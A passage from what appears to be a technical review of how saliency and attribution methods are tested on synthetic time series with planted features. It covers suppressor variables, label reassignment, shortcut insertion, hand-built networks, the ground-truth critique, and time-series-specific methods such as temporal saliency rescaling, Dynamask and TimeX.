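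The second input is pure disturbance, and a model that sees only $x_2$ can do no better than chance. But $x_1-x_2$ equals $z$ exactly, so the best model gives $x_2$ a weight as large as the weight on $x_1$, with the opposite sign. In a more general version, the two inputs contain Gaussian noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best linear classifier then has weights in the ratio

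$$w_1:w_2=1:-\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

In the autoregressive background of Ismail and colleagues, each value is 0.9 times the one before plus fresh noise, so an unplanted step can help a classifier use a planted one. If a single planted step is raised by 1 in the positive class and lowered by 1 in the negative class, a classifier that sees only this step is right 67 percent of the time, because the background has a standard deviation of 2.3. If the classifier also sees the unplanted step just before, it can subtract 0.9 times that value, which removes most of the background and raises its accuracy to 84 percent. The earlier step helps even though it has the same distribution in both classes and the mask marks it as outside the planted feature.

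The effect is just as strong for a longer block. If the block covers 15 steps of one channel, away from the ends of the record, the best linear classifier has a weight of 0.91 on the first and last planted steps, 0.01 on each of the 13 steps between them, and −0.9 on the unplanted step at either side. About 48 percent of the total weight, ignoring signs, lies outside the mask. A trained network may not learn these weights, especially when many channels contain the same evidence, but if it did, a faithful gradient map would look half wrong. The problem does not occur in independent Gaussian noise, where $c$ is zero.

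Researchers disagree about whether a method should mark a suppressor as important. Wilming and colleagues derived the scores that common methods give in the two-input problem and found that most of them, including gradients, assign importance to $x_2$. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider this a serious fault because people use explanations to learn which inputs are related to the target. They propose a necessary condition, the statistical association property, which requires that a method mark an input as important only if the input is statistically associated with the target. Their example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model uses age to correct for it, and a doctor who sees age highlighted may conclude that age is a risk factor. A perturbation test would not reveal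 the mistake, because removing a suppressor makes the model less accurate.

However, an explanation that credits age is faithful to the model in this example, because changing the recorded age while leaving the blood pressure alone changes the prediction. Haufe and colleagues point out that the effect on the prediction can differ if the change in the suppressor also changes the other input. In their simplest example the two effects cancel, and they ask what it means for a model to "use" such a feature. An older method, Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output and gives $x_2$ a score of zero. It satisfies the statistical association property but leaves out an input that the model needs. To test faithfulness, the experimenter should either avoid backgrounds that create suppressors or count the suppressors as part of the correct answer.

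### Reassigning the labels

Zhou and colleagues designed a procedure that forces an accurate model to use the planted feature, even in natural data full of other cues. It begins by weakening those cues. For a two-class dataset, the experimenter keeps each example's label with probability $r$ and flips it otherwise. The flips are independent of the input, so a classifier that recovers every original label will match the new labels only a fraction $r$ of the time. One that always gives the opposite answer will match them a fraction $1-r$ of the time. No classifier that relies on the original features can have an expected accuracy above

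$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

The experimenter then adds the planted feature according to the new label, for example by putting a watermark on every image whose new label is positive. A classifier can reach 100 percent accuracy by checking for the watermark. If $r=0.8$ and the model's expected accuracy is 95 percent, the model must be using the watermark, because the original features alone allow at most 80 percent. For more than two classes, the experimenter uses a table of probabilities $R_{ij}$ that an example of class $i$ receives the label $j$. Expected accuracy without the planted feature then cannot exceed the largest entry in the table.

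On a finite test set, a classifier that ignores the planted feature may exceed the ceiling by luck. With $N$ test examples, the probability that it reaches an accuracy of $p$ or more is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN\rfloor}^{N}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

When $r=0.5$, the new labels are coin flips and the ceiling is 50 percent. Suppose a classifier gets 14 of 20 test records right. A classifier that ignored the planted feature would do at least this well about 6 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the feature is being used. If it gets 140 of 200 right, the accuracy is the same, but the probability falls below one in 100 million.

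Zhou and colleagues used $r=0.5$ in their main image experiment. They took photographs of two easily confused bird species, assigned the labels at random, and altered the images in the positive class by adding a watermark, blurring the edges, darkening the center, shifting the colors of a stripe or adding noise to a stripe. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95 percent accuracy on the test images. With 200 test images, random guessing would reach 95 percent accuracy with a probability of about $10^{-44}$. The comparison of saliency methods used only these 70 networks, and none of the methods consistently placed nearly all its attribution on the altered region.

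A model that exceeds the ceiling must make some use of the planted feature, but it may also use other features. At $r=0.5$, a nearly perfect model has almost no other source of information about the label. At $r=0.8$, the original features are still informative, and how credit should be divided depends on how it is defined. Zhou and colleagues apply Shapley values to the model's accuracy and find that, for a perfect classifier, the planted region should receive a share of at least $1.5-r$, or 70 percent at $r=0.8$. They note an odd consequence of their formula. It treats a planted feature that matches every label as worth the model's full accuracy, so at $r=1$ the feature gets at least half the credit even if the model ignores it.

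### The joint effective region

Label reassignment does not stop a model from using the absence of the planted feature. Zhou and colleagues therefore score the map against the joint effective region. The effective region of a manipulation is the set of positions whose values it changes, and the joint effective region is the union over all manipulations that any class could receive. In their example, images of one class have a watermark at the top edge and images of the other have one at the bottom edge. A model may use only the top edge and predict the second class whenever there is no watermark there. For an image with its watermark at the bottom, the correct explanation is then the empty top edge. This explanation would be scored as wrong against a mask of the watermark actually present, but it is scored as correct against the joint effective region because that region covers both edges.

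Likewise, if only faulty pump records have a bump at steps 10 to 15, those steps are also the correct explanation for a "no fault" prediction, and the experimenter can score explanations of healthy records against them.

This conflicts with placing the window at random, because if the bump can occur anywhere, the joint region is the whole record and every map gets a perfect score. Zhou and colleagues compromise by placing the watermark at random inside a fixed rectangle and counting the whole rectangle as the effective region. Rescaling a record after planting the feature has a similar effect to letting the bump occur anywhere. It changes every value, so the effective region is by definition the whole record.

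Suppressors are an exception to Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that nothing outside the joint region can contribute to high accuracy. To detect whether someone has darkened the center of a photograph, a network may compare the center with its surroundings, because some photographs are dark all over. The surroundings help even though they are unrelated to the random label. An accurate model must still use something inside the region, so a map that leaves the region blank is wrong. But a perfect map might put some of its attribution outside the region, or cover only part of it.

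### Checking the trained model

Random labels make the original task impossible to learn, whereas a real model usually combines a shortcut with legitimate evidence. To keep that mixture, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, took three text classification datasets, two of film reviews and one of toxic comments, and enlarged each by 20 percent with altered copies of its own texts. They inserted special tokens that don't occur in the original data into each copy and set its label according to those tokens, regardless of the rest of the text.

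They used three rules. In the simplest, one token means class 0 and another means class 1. In the second, those tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present. In the third, both tokens are present and their order determines the label. They then checked two things:

| Check | Required result | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model trained on the mixed data on texts that all contain the shortcut | Close to 100% | At least 99.7% for every model and rule | The model did not learn the shortcut, or lets the rest of the text override it |
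| Test a model of the same design, trained only on the original data, on the same texts | Chance | 50% | The ordinary words in these texts predict the label |

Both results are needed. Near-perfect accuracy alone could come from ordinary words if the inserted label happened to agree with the sentiment of the review. Chance accuracy for the comparison model shows that the ordinary words don't help, but not whether the other model learned the rule. Together, the results leave the insertion as the only source of the extra accuracy. Bastings and colleagues also tried test texts in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

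The mixture of data closes two of the gaps described above. Ordinary reviews contain no class token, so the model has to judge them by their sentiment and can't treat the absence of one token as evidence for the other class. It judged these reviews with an average loss of at most 0.6 percentage points. For the two rules that involve several tokens, Bastings and colleagues also placed single special tokens in some ordinary texts without changing the label. This discourages the model from responding to one token alone and makes the altered texts less conspicuous.

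The comparison model was not trained on altered texts, so its score of 50 percent does not rule out the possibility that the insertion code left some other trace of the label. Bastings and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing the insertion points at random. A further check would be to delete the special tokens from the test texts and confirm that the shortcut model's accuracy also falls to 50 percent. For the pump, the equivalent is to overwrite the bump with fresh noise. If the classifier still identifies the faulty records, it is using another cue, such as a change in the scale of the surrounding noise.

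Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, check a trained model in more detail. Each of their images has the letter A, the letter B or no letter, and may have a large box, a small box, both or neither, which makes 12 combinations. In one task, the label is positive only if both boxes are present. They test the model on new images of every combination, and they compare images that differ in a single object to confirm which objects change the prediction. This procedure would expose a failure on one combination that average accuracy could hide. For images missing one or both boxes, they list no object as the correct explanation, because the negative answer depends on a box being absent.

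Miró-Nicolau and colleagues go further and take the correct answer from the model itself. They trace the outlines of synthetic birds to produce time series, remove one body part, trace the outline again, and use the change in the model's output as the part's true importance. The framework they build on includes birds with missing parts in the model's training data, so that the altered inputs resemble its training data. They argue that the method works even for inaccurate models because it measures what the model does. Their time-series classifier has an F1 score of only 0.63. But removing one part at a time is a form of occlusion, so parts that can substitute for each other get a true importance of zero. It also favors attribution methods that work like occlusion.

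### Writing the rule into the network

An experimenter can construct a model's weights directly instead of training them, which avoids the question of what the model learned. In 2020, Hao built LSTMs whose weights follow known rules for recognizing simple formal languages. Tracr, a compiler, translates short programs into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench is a set of transformers that are trained, but in a way that forces their internal parts to follow a known circuit. Their weights are therefore more like those of an ordinary network than constructed weights are.

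Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, pair small hand-built networks with synthetic data so that each pair tests one kind of behavior, as a unit test checks one function of a program. In one pair the output depends on an input being zero, as a prediction about a patient would depend on a heart rate of zero. Gradient times input gives that input a score of zero because it multiplies the gradient by the input's value. Since the network's formula is known, the error must come from the explanation method. Lee and colleagues argue that ground truth from synthetic data is trustworthy only with hand-built models, because different models can fit the same data equally well.

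The drawback is that nobody uses such networks for real work. Bastings and colleagues preferred trained models for this reason, warning that findings from networks with built-in rules may not hold for real datasets. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, provide direct evidence that the details of construction matter. They set the weights of 14 graph networks by hand so that each detects one chemical pattern in a molecule. Each network made no errors when tested on more than five million molecules without its pattern and on molecules that contain it. They built each network with two alternative final steps, one taking a maximum over the atoms and the other multiplying terms together. Both versions give the same classifications, but integrated gradients ranked the pattern's atoms above all others in every molecule containing the pattern for 11 of the 14 patterns with the product,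 and for only one with the maximum.

A score on a hand-built network therefore depends partly on how the builder wrote the rule. Matuszek and colleagues also constructed a network on which integrated gradients spreads its attribution across the whole molecule, even though the network detects the pattern reliably. They present their networks as a way to isolate and study failures, and do not claim that the same failures occur, or are as common, in other architectures. A trained network is more typical, but the experimenter is less certain what rule it follows.

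### The critique by Rawal and colleagues

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, reject comparing explanations with a fixed answer. Their main principle, model relativism, is that an explanation's score should depend on the model it explains. An evaluation that assigns one correct region to each input violates this, because it would give the same explanation the same score whether or not the model used that region. Their second principle is that the correct answer should be able to vary between inputs. The third is that a score should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs, which rules out most perturbation tests.

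For a linear model of two inputs with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, those weights are the correct explanation. Common scores, however, compare only the order and signs of the attributions. An explanation that gives both inputs positive importance, and more to the first, therefore gets the same score whether the model's weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98, although these are very different models. A binary mask is even coarser. It treats every planted position alike, so it can't distinguish a model that uses the whole bump from one that uses a single step.

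For time series, Baer replies that an accurate model probably relies on the planted feature if nothing else distinguishes the classes, but concedes that a model may exploit an unintended difference between them. Label reassignment provides a stronger reply, because the experimenter takes the model into account by applying the mask only to models that exceed the ceiling and discarding the rest. The two checks of Bastings and colleagues do the same for inserted words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits their protocol with supplying ground truth about what the model relies on, which human annotations cannot supply. The critique is correct about masks used without verification. After verification, it still applies to differences inside the planted region and to any suppressors outside it.

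In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue that comparison with ground truth hides differences between models that make equally good predictions. This is a danger with natural data, where one model may use a protected attribute and another a harmless substitute. In the bird experiment with random labels, however, every accurate model must use the altered region, so accurate models can differ only in how they use it and in what else they use.

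Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, an alternative that needs no mask. For each record, AXE takes the few inputs that the explanation ranks highest, finds the records most similar on those inputs alone, and checks whether the model's predictions for these neighbors match its prediction for the record. In ten comparisons with models built to hide their reliance on race or gender from LIME or SHAP, AXE always gave higher scores to explanations that named the protected attribute. One perturbation score failed in three of the ten comparisons and another in seven.

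But AXE measures how well an input predicts the model's output, which can differ from whether the model uses it. Suppose two pump sensors always give identical readings and the classifier is connected to only one. An explanation that names the wrong sensor gets the same AXE score as one that names the right one. AXE's only information about the model is its predictions on the dataset, so two models that agree on every record get identical scores for the same explanation, even if they use different inputs. Rawal and colleagues developed AXE for tables, where a column has the same meaning in every row. In a time series with a moving bump, step 12 can be part of the bump in one record and noise in the next, so comparing records at that step would often miss the feature even if the explanation found it.

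## Standard saliency methods on planted time series

Ismail and colleagues built their 70 datasets to test whether attribution methods developed for images also work on series with many channels. Their 2020 experiment was the first broad comparison of this kind, and later studies still build on it. They ran ten methods, including four described earlier: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between noisy copies of the record and a reference input, and Deep SHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over several reference inputs. Three methods change the record and measure the effect on the output. Occlusion overwrites a block of neighboring values, ablation overwrites single values or chosen groups, and permutation swaps values between records. The tenth method, Shapley value sampling, estimates Shapley values from a random sample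 of the orders in which inputs can be added.

They applied these methods to four kinds of classifier: an LSTM, a temporal convolutional network, a transformer, and an LSTM with input-cell attention, a component they had designed a year earlier. They reported results only for models with accuracy above 95 percent. Chance accuracy is 50 percent and only the planted block distinguishes the classes, so each of these models must use some part of it. For the random control, they picked one of the methods at random and shuffled its attribution values across the record. The shuffled map keeps the original mix of large and small values. This matters because their scores weight each position by its attribution, and attributions fall off exponentially with rank for every method except ablation.

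Many of the real maps did little better than the shuffled ones. On the plain LSTM, masking the positions that a method ranked highest did not clearly lower accuracy faster than masking random positions. On the temporal convolutional network, masking the positions ranked highest by plain gradients and SmoothGrad caused the steepest fall in accuracy on every dataset, but in this benchmark a steep fall usually went with low precision and recall. No method was clearly best at finding the planted positions, and the choice of network made more difference than the choice of method.

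### Right steps, wrong channels

Ismail and colleagues scored the maps separately for time steps and for channels, which they call features. The AUPRC was higher for time steps. For channels, recall was very high and precision very low, because a map that gave one channel a high value at a time step usually gave nearly every other channel a high value too.

Suppose the planted block covers 30 channels for 30 steps in a record of 50 channels and 50 steps, and a map highlights all 50 channels at only those 30 steps. The map marks 1,500 positions, including all 900 planted ones, so recall is 1 and precision is 0.6. The same error would lower precision much more or much less if the block had a different shape.

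| Planted block | Planted positions | Positions marked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 channels for 30 steps | 900 | 1,500 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 40 channels for 3 steps | 120 | 150 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 3 channels for 40 steps | 120 | 2,000 | 0.06 | 1 |

The second block resembles a brief disturbance across a whole plant, and the map is nearly right. The third resembles a few faulty sensors. An engineer with 50 sensors on a pump would learn from this map when something went wrong, but not which sensors to inspect.

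### What might cause the confusion

To look for a cause, Ismail and colleagues gave the same records to an ordinary image network, whose filters slide along both the channel and time axes. On the Middle Box data, the image network's gradients were largest where both the channel and the time step were informative. The temporal convolutional network's gradients varied along the time axis but didn't separate the informative channels from the others.

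They also arranged handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels as time series in three ways: 28 channels over 28 steps, two channels over 392 steps, and one channel over 784 steps. The temporal convolutional network's maps were easy to read for the single-channel version and harder for the other two. This comparison relies on example maps judged by eye, so it is weaker evidence than the scores on the boxes. Ismail and colleagues concluded that saliency maps fail when the input mixes the channel and time axes, but they left the exact mathematical mechanism open. They also warned against treating time series as images in general, because this often makes the model less accurate and the input larger.

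The design of the networks may partly explain this. In a temporal convolutional network, each first-layer filter covers all channels at once and slides only through time, so the gradient for a channel passes through that channel's fixed weights in the filters. If the box can appear in any channel, the filters need some weight on all of them. For example, a classifier could average the 50 channels at each step. A box of 30 raised channels lifts this average by 0.6 in Gaussian noise, more than four times the average's standard deviation of 0.14, so the classifier could be almost perfect. Its gradient is identical for all 50 channels, so a gradient map that highlights every channel would be faithful to the model, even though its precision against the mask is only 0.6.

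This can't be the whole explanation. Gradient times input would do better than plain gradients on the averaging classifier. In the positive class, it would rank a planted value above an unplanted one from the same step 76 percent of the time. But in the experiment, methods that take the size of the input into account had no clear advantage. A moving box also doesn't explain the errors on the Middle Box data, where the informative channels never change, unless training left substantial weights on the other channels. An experimenter could check for such weights by replacing the unplanted channels with fresh noise and measuring how much the output changes.

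### Fading saliency in recurrent networks

The plain LSTM has an additional problem, which the same group had described a year earlier. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that its gradient maps favor the last few steps of a record wherever the planted feature is. Write $h_t$ for the hidden state at step $t$, $T$ for the last step, and $J_i$ for the derivative of $h_i$ with respect to the state before it. The gradient for an early input is then

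$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T}\;J_T\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_{t+1}\;\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

In the pump record, the gradient for step 10 contains 40 of the factors $J_i$. If the network's recurrent weights are small, each factor is roughly a product of numbers between 0 and 1. One of these numbers is the forget gate, which sets how much of its old summary the LSTM keeps. If the factors average 0.9, 1.5 percent of the signal from step 10 survives to step 50. If they average 0.99, 67 percent survives. The amount of fading therefore depends on how the network has learned to set its gates.

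Input-cell attention gives the gradient a shorter route. At each step, the LSTM normally receives only the current input. With the new component, it receives weighted averages of all inputs up to that step:

$$A_t=\text{softmax}\left(W_2\tanh(W_1X_t^{T})\right),\qquad M_t=A_tX_t$$

Here $X_t$ holds the inputs so far, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weights, and each row of $A_t$ is one set of attention weights over the steps. The matrix $M_t$, or the average of its rows, replaces the current input. At the last step, the network connects directly to every earlier input, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the chain of hidden states.

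Ismail and colleagues tested this on Gaussian noise with 100 channels and 100 steps, planting a box near the beginning, in the middle or near the end. The table shows the overlap between the gradient map and the record, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

| Network | Box at steps 0–30 | Box at steps 30–70 | Box at steps 70–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 (53.4%) | 0.000 (98.6%) | 0.019 (100%) |
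| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.000 (50.7%) | 0.000 (53.2%) | 0.013 (100%) |
| LSTM with self-attention over its hidden states | 0.048 (100%) | 0.048 (100%) | 0.045 (100%) |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.110 (100%) |

The zeros for the early box don't measure the quality of the maps, because those two networks performed at chance and had not learned a planted feature that the maps could reveal. The LSTM on the middle box was right 98.6 percent of the time, so it used the box, but its map had no measurable overlap with the box, which is a clear failure of the map. The overlap score is the weighted Jaccard similarity between the map and the absolute values of the record, calculated as the sum of the smaller value at each position divided by the sum of the larger. Because the record includes noise, even a map that exactly matched the box would score well below 1,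 so the scores around 0.1 are less poor than they look.

The group also found the problem in brain scans. In one experiment, each record showed a person performing a task and then resting. A model trained on the rest periods alone did no better than chance, so those steps could serve as a negative control. But more than 70 percent of the top-ranked tenth of positions in the plain LSTM's maps came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the plain LSTM's accuracy by 2 percent, while removing the positions ranked highest in the input-cell model's maps lowered it by 6 percent. The plain LSTM was evidently using earlier steps that its own gradient map missed.

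Input-cell attention changes the network rather than the explanation method, so someone who already has a trained LSTM would have to train a different model, and the maps would describe that new model. The change can also affect accuracy. When the box moved between records, the input-cell network reached only 77.6 percent accuracy, while the LSTM with self-attention reached 100 percent. Fading can't account for the confusion between channels, because that confusion also appears in networks with short paths from the output to every step, such as the transformer.

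### Temporal saliency rescaling

Because the maps usually found the right steps, Ismail and colleagues proposed handling steps and channels one after the other. Their procedure, temporal saliency rescaling, can be added to any attribution method. Let $R(X)$ be the attribution method's map for the record $X$.

1. Set all channels at step $t$ to zero, compute a new map, and add up the absolute changes over all positions. The sum is the time relevance of the step, $\Delta_t^{\text{time}}$.
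2. If the time relevance exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, zero out one channel at a time and add up the changes in the map in the same way. Each sum is the relevance of a channel, $\Delta_i^{\text{feature}}$. At steps below the threshold, this score is zero.
3. Multiply the two scores to get the new attribution for channel $i$ at step $t$:

$$R^{\text{TSR}}_{i,t}=\Delta_i^{\text{feature}}\times\Delta_t^{\text{time}}$$

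The published algorithm is ambiguous about the second step. The formula in the main paper by Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) sets the whole channel to zero, but the version in their *Supplementary Material* changes only the value at time step $t$.

Rescaling takes about $T+T(1-\alpha)N$ attribution runs for $T$ steps and $N$ channels, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of steps that the threshold excludes. With 50 steps, 50 channels and a threshold of 0.9, only five steps reach the second stage, and the total is $50+5\times50=300$ runs. Without a threshold it would be 2,550. If each run uses integrated gradients with 50 points along the path, the 300 runs require 15,000 gradient computations for one record.

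Two versions need fewer runs. One masks channels in groups. The other scores each step and each channel separately and multiplies the scores, which takes only $T+N=100$ runs. This works well enough for a single box, but if one set of channels matters early in the record and another matters late, the product also marks the first set as important late and the second as important early.

On the temporal convolutional network, adding rescaling to plain gradients gave the best results in the comparison. The table's accuracy area is the area under the model's accuracy curve as masking proceeds, so a lower value means accuracy falls faster.

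| Method | Middle Box, AUPRC | Middle Box, accuracy area | Moving Box, AUPRC | Moving Box, accuracy area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 64.9 | 0.225 | 95.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 64.0 | 0.241 | 92.9 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 68.3 | 0.288 | 94.1 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 62.2 | 0.335 | 84.0 |

Ismail and colleagues weight precision and recall by saliency, so the chance level for AUPRC is not simply the share of the record that the planted box fills. An AUPRC of 0.331 is therefore not necessarily worse than chance, even though the box fills more than 35 percent of these records. The comparison includes no random baseline to show what the chance level is. The gains over plain gradients are still meaningful, at about a fifth on Middle Box and a half on Moving Box.

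Rescaling did not improve SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP. Both add random noise, so two maps of the same record differ even when nothing has been masked, and the sums in the first two steps include this difference. Rescaling also measures changes in the map instead of changes in the output. The gradient of a linear model is the same for every input, so masking never changes it, and the rescaled map is zero everywhere. The procedure therefore works only if the network is nonlinear, and Ismail and colleagues offer no theory of when the nonlinearity will help identify the right channel. *WinTSR* (2024) later adapted the procedure to windows of time.

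### Later tests and contrary results

Later studies have used different data, networks and scores, so none is a strict replication. *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) begins with two objections to the benchmark. The first is that a constant shift in level is a static property, whereas real tasks usually depend on how values change over time. The second is that scoring against the mask assumes that the model uses all of the planted block and nothing outside it.

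They therefore scored maps by their effect on the model. They used the synthetic records of FreqSum, in which the class depends on the sum of the frequencies of two bursts in different channels. They trained three networks on records in which noise replaced random stretches, up to 80 percent of each record, so that damaged records would resemble the training data. They then replaced positions in each record, starting with those with the highest positive attributions, and measured the relative drop in the model's score. The area under the resulting curve is close to 1 if the score collapses after only a few replacements.

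| Method | Bidirectional LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.943 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.480 | 0.659 | 0.929 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.439 | 0.717 | 0.800 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.392 | 0.673 | 0.943 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.381 | 0.626 | 0.652 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.291 | 0.335 | 0.362 |
| Random order | 0.302 | 0.312 | 0.407 |

Five of the six methods clearly beat the random order on every network. The exception is Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model to altered copies of the record, as LIME does. It probably needs far more copies than is practical when a record has 3,000 positions. The recurrent network again gave the lowest scores, which fits the 2020 finding that the choice of network matters a great deal.

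The transformer's results are hard to reconcile with general confusion between channels. An area of 0.943 means that the score must have lost half its value, on average, before 12 percent of the record was removed. The two bursts occupy 6.7 percent of the record, but the same time windows across all six channels can occupy 40 percent. If a map gave equal values to every channel in those windows, the bursts would be removed much more slowly. This evidence is indirect, because Turbé and colleagues did not report overlap with the planted bursts. Their records also have six channels instead of 50, and training on damaged records may have produced clearer maps.

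The attributions also failed to measure the relative importance of positions, although they ranked the positions well. A position with an attribution of 0.1 out of a total of 1 did not necessarily account for a tenth of the prediction.

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) reports another favorable result, for a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, tested on Switch-Feature, a synthetic dataset in which the relevant channel changes over time. Integrated gradients had an AUP of 0.918 and an AUR of 0.433, the reverse of the pattern in the 2020 benchmark. The high AUP means that nearly all the inputs with strong attributions were planted. The low AUR need not mean that the map missed the other planted inputs, since AUR also falls when a few attributions are much larger than the others.

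Two newer methods that learn a mask located the planted positions better than integrated gradients did, but integrated gradients scored higher on a perturbation test that Jang and colleagues designed. The test removes positions one at a time, in order of absolute attribution, and adds up the absolute changes in the output. They argue that removing many positions at once lets positive and negative evidence cancel, which penalizes methods that find both. Their test has a bias in the other direction, because alternating between positive and negative positions makes the output swing back and forth, which can inflate the score, as they acknowledge.

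The results of Baer and colleagues suggest that single-channel data isn't easy for saliency methods either, so confusion between channels may not be the main problem. Averaged over their two networks, eight datasets and two classes, the AUPRC, corrected so that chance is 0, was about 0.30 for plain gradients, 0.27 for integrated gradients and 0.22 for occlusion. Part of the shortfall may come from masks that cover more steps than the model used. Scores ranged widely, from 0.75 for gradients on one class of pulses to below chance on some level shifts. Integrated gradients took more computation than plain gradients but wasn't consistently better. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* gives an example from the single-channel FreqShapes data in which integrated gradients marked much larger areas than the planted spikes.

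The later results support a narrower claim than the general failure reported in 2020. Standard methods often give real information about which positions influence the model's output, but how much they give depends heavily on the network and the planted feature. Confusion between channels is well documented for constant boxes in records with many channels, but it has not been shown to occur in all multichannel series.

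### Whether the results carry over to real data

Before the benchmark by Ismail and colleagues was published, one reviewer doubted that its datasets covered most of the difficulties of real data. Another regarded most of the datasets as images with one axis relabeled as time, and argued that the conclusion about mixed axes reflected how the data were generated more than it reflected the attribution methods. The published benchmark includes autoregressive and other time-dependent backgrounds, but its planted features are mostly rectangles, and its channels are independent, unlike the sensors on a real machine. Reviewers also noted that the paper had no theory of why the methods failed and no guidance on choosing the threshold for rescaling.

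The area chair at NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, agreed that the synthetic results might not support conclusions about real datasets, but found the benchmark appealing as "a sort of a 'unit test'". If a method can't find a constant box that the model demonstrably relies on, users have a reason to distrust it on hospital records, though finding the box would be only weak evidence that the method works there.

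Some studies have directly tested whether results on synthetic data transfer to real data. Ismail and colleagues found that attributions on brain scans fall off with rank in much the same way as on synthetic records, but this shows only how the values are distributed, not whether they are in the right place. The brain-scan experiment with rest periods is more informative because the experimenters knew that part of each record was useless. Turbé and colleagues compared their synthetic results with those on vehicle sensor data and electrocardiograms and found them broadly consistent. Shapley value sampling had or tied for the highest score in eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset.

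They also examined a transformer trained to detect right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. The map from Shapley value sampling highlighted a compact region that cardiologists use for this diagnosis. It also showed the model relying almost entirely on one of the 12 leads, although doctors commonly check others too. The match with medical practice makes the map plausible. The evidence that it is faithful to the model is the perturbation score on the electrocardiograms, which was 0.619 for this method and 0.156 for a random order.

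## Explanation methods designed for time series

Standard attribution methods score each reading separately, but the evidence in a time series is often a shape that spans many readings. Removing one reading from a heartbeat hardly changes its shape, and replacing a whole stretch with zeros creates a new shape. Researchers have designed explanation methods to deal with this and usually report that they score better than integrated gradients on planted data, though in nearly all of these comparisons the researchers are testing their own method.

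### A mask learned for each record

Dynamask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced in 2021, searches for a part of the record that is enough to keep the model's output unchanged. It gives each position a mask value $M_t$ between 0 and 1 and blends the record $X$ with a baseline $B$, such as an average:

$$X'_t=M_tX_t+(1-M_t)B_t$$

A position with a mask value of 1 keeps its reading, and a position with a mask value of 0 gets the baseline. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask so that the model's output on $X'$ stays close to its output on $X$. A mask of ones would do this perfectly, so the objective also has to penalize large masks:

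$$M^*=\arg\min_M\;\mathcal L\bigl(S(X),S(X')\bigr)+\lambda\,\Omega(M)$$

Here $\mathcal L$ measures the change in output, $\Omega$ the size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off. The finished mask is the saliency map.

Because the search changes many positions together, it can find evidence that one-at-a-time occlusion misses. But it may return only part of the evidence, because it keeps only enough to preserve the output. If any one of steps 10 to 15 is sufficient for the pump classifier to output "fault", the smallest mask keeps one step and drops the other five, which gives perfect precision but a recall of one in six.

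Dynamask's results fit this pattern. *ShapeX* compares explanation methods on 800-step records whose class depends on how many copies of a motif, a short pattern, they contain. For a transformer, Dynamask and integrated gradients had nearly the same AUP (0.47 and 0.48), but their AURs were 0.07 and 0.47. Dynamask's search is also slow because it starts again for every record. In *CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026), Dynamask took 385 seconds on one dataset, while a method with a pretrained mask generator took 21.

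### A surrogate trained to match the model

TimeX, which Queen and colleagues introduced along with FreqShapes and their other planted datasets, trains one network to produce masks for all records. The masked records go to a second network, the surrogate, which learns to arrange them the way the original model arranges the full records. Let $z_i$ be the original model's internal representation of record $i$, and $z_i^E$ the surrogate's representation of the masked version. Training reduces the mismatch between the two sets of distances $D$:

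$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\bigl[D(z_i,z_j)-D(z_i^E,z_j^E)\bigr]^2$$

Under TimeX, two pump records that the classifier represents as similar should stay similar after masking. This requirement is stricter than matching the predicted class, which a surrogate could do in many ways. It also makes TimeX a white-box tool, because training requires the original model's internal representations. Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) object to this dependence in *TimeSAE* and add that the surrogate may still give inconsistent explanations.

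TimeX++, a 2024 successor to TimeX, addresses masked records that no longer resemble the training data and masks that satisfy the objective trivially. It follows the information bottleneck principle, under which an explanation should keep what determines the label and as little else as possible. Each record it generates is meant to keep the original record's predicted label and look like ordinary data.

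### Scores for whole motifs

ShapeX scores segments instead of single steps. It works in four stages:

1. Learn a few shapelets, which are short patterns that help tell the classes apart. Training pushes them to predict the label, to resemble stretches of real records, and to differ from one another.
2. Slide the shapelets along a new record and mark the stretches where each one matches strongly. These stretches become the segments.
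3. Remove segments in different combinations, drawing a straight line across each gap to avoid abrupt edges, and compute each segment's Shapley value from the changes in the classifier's output.
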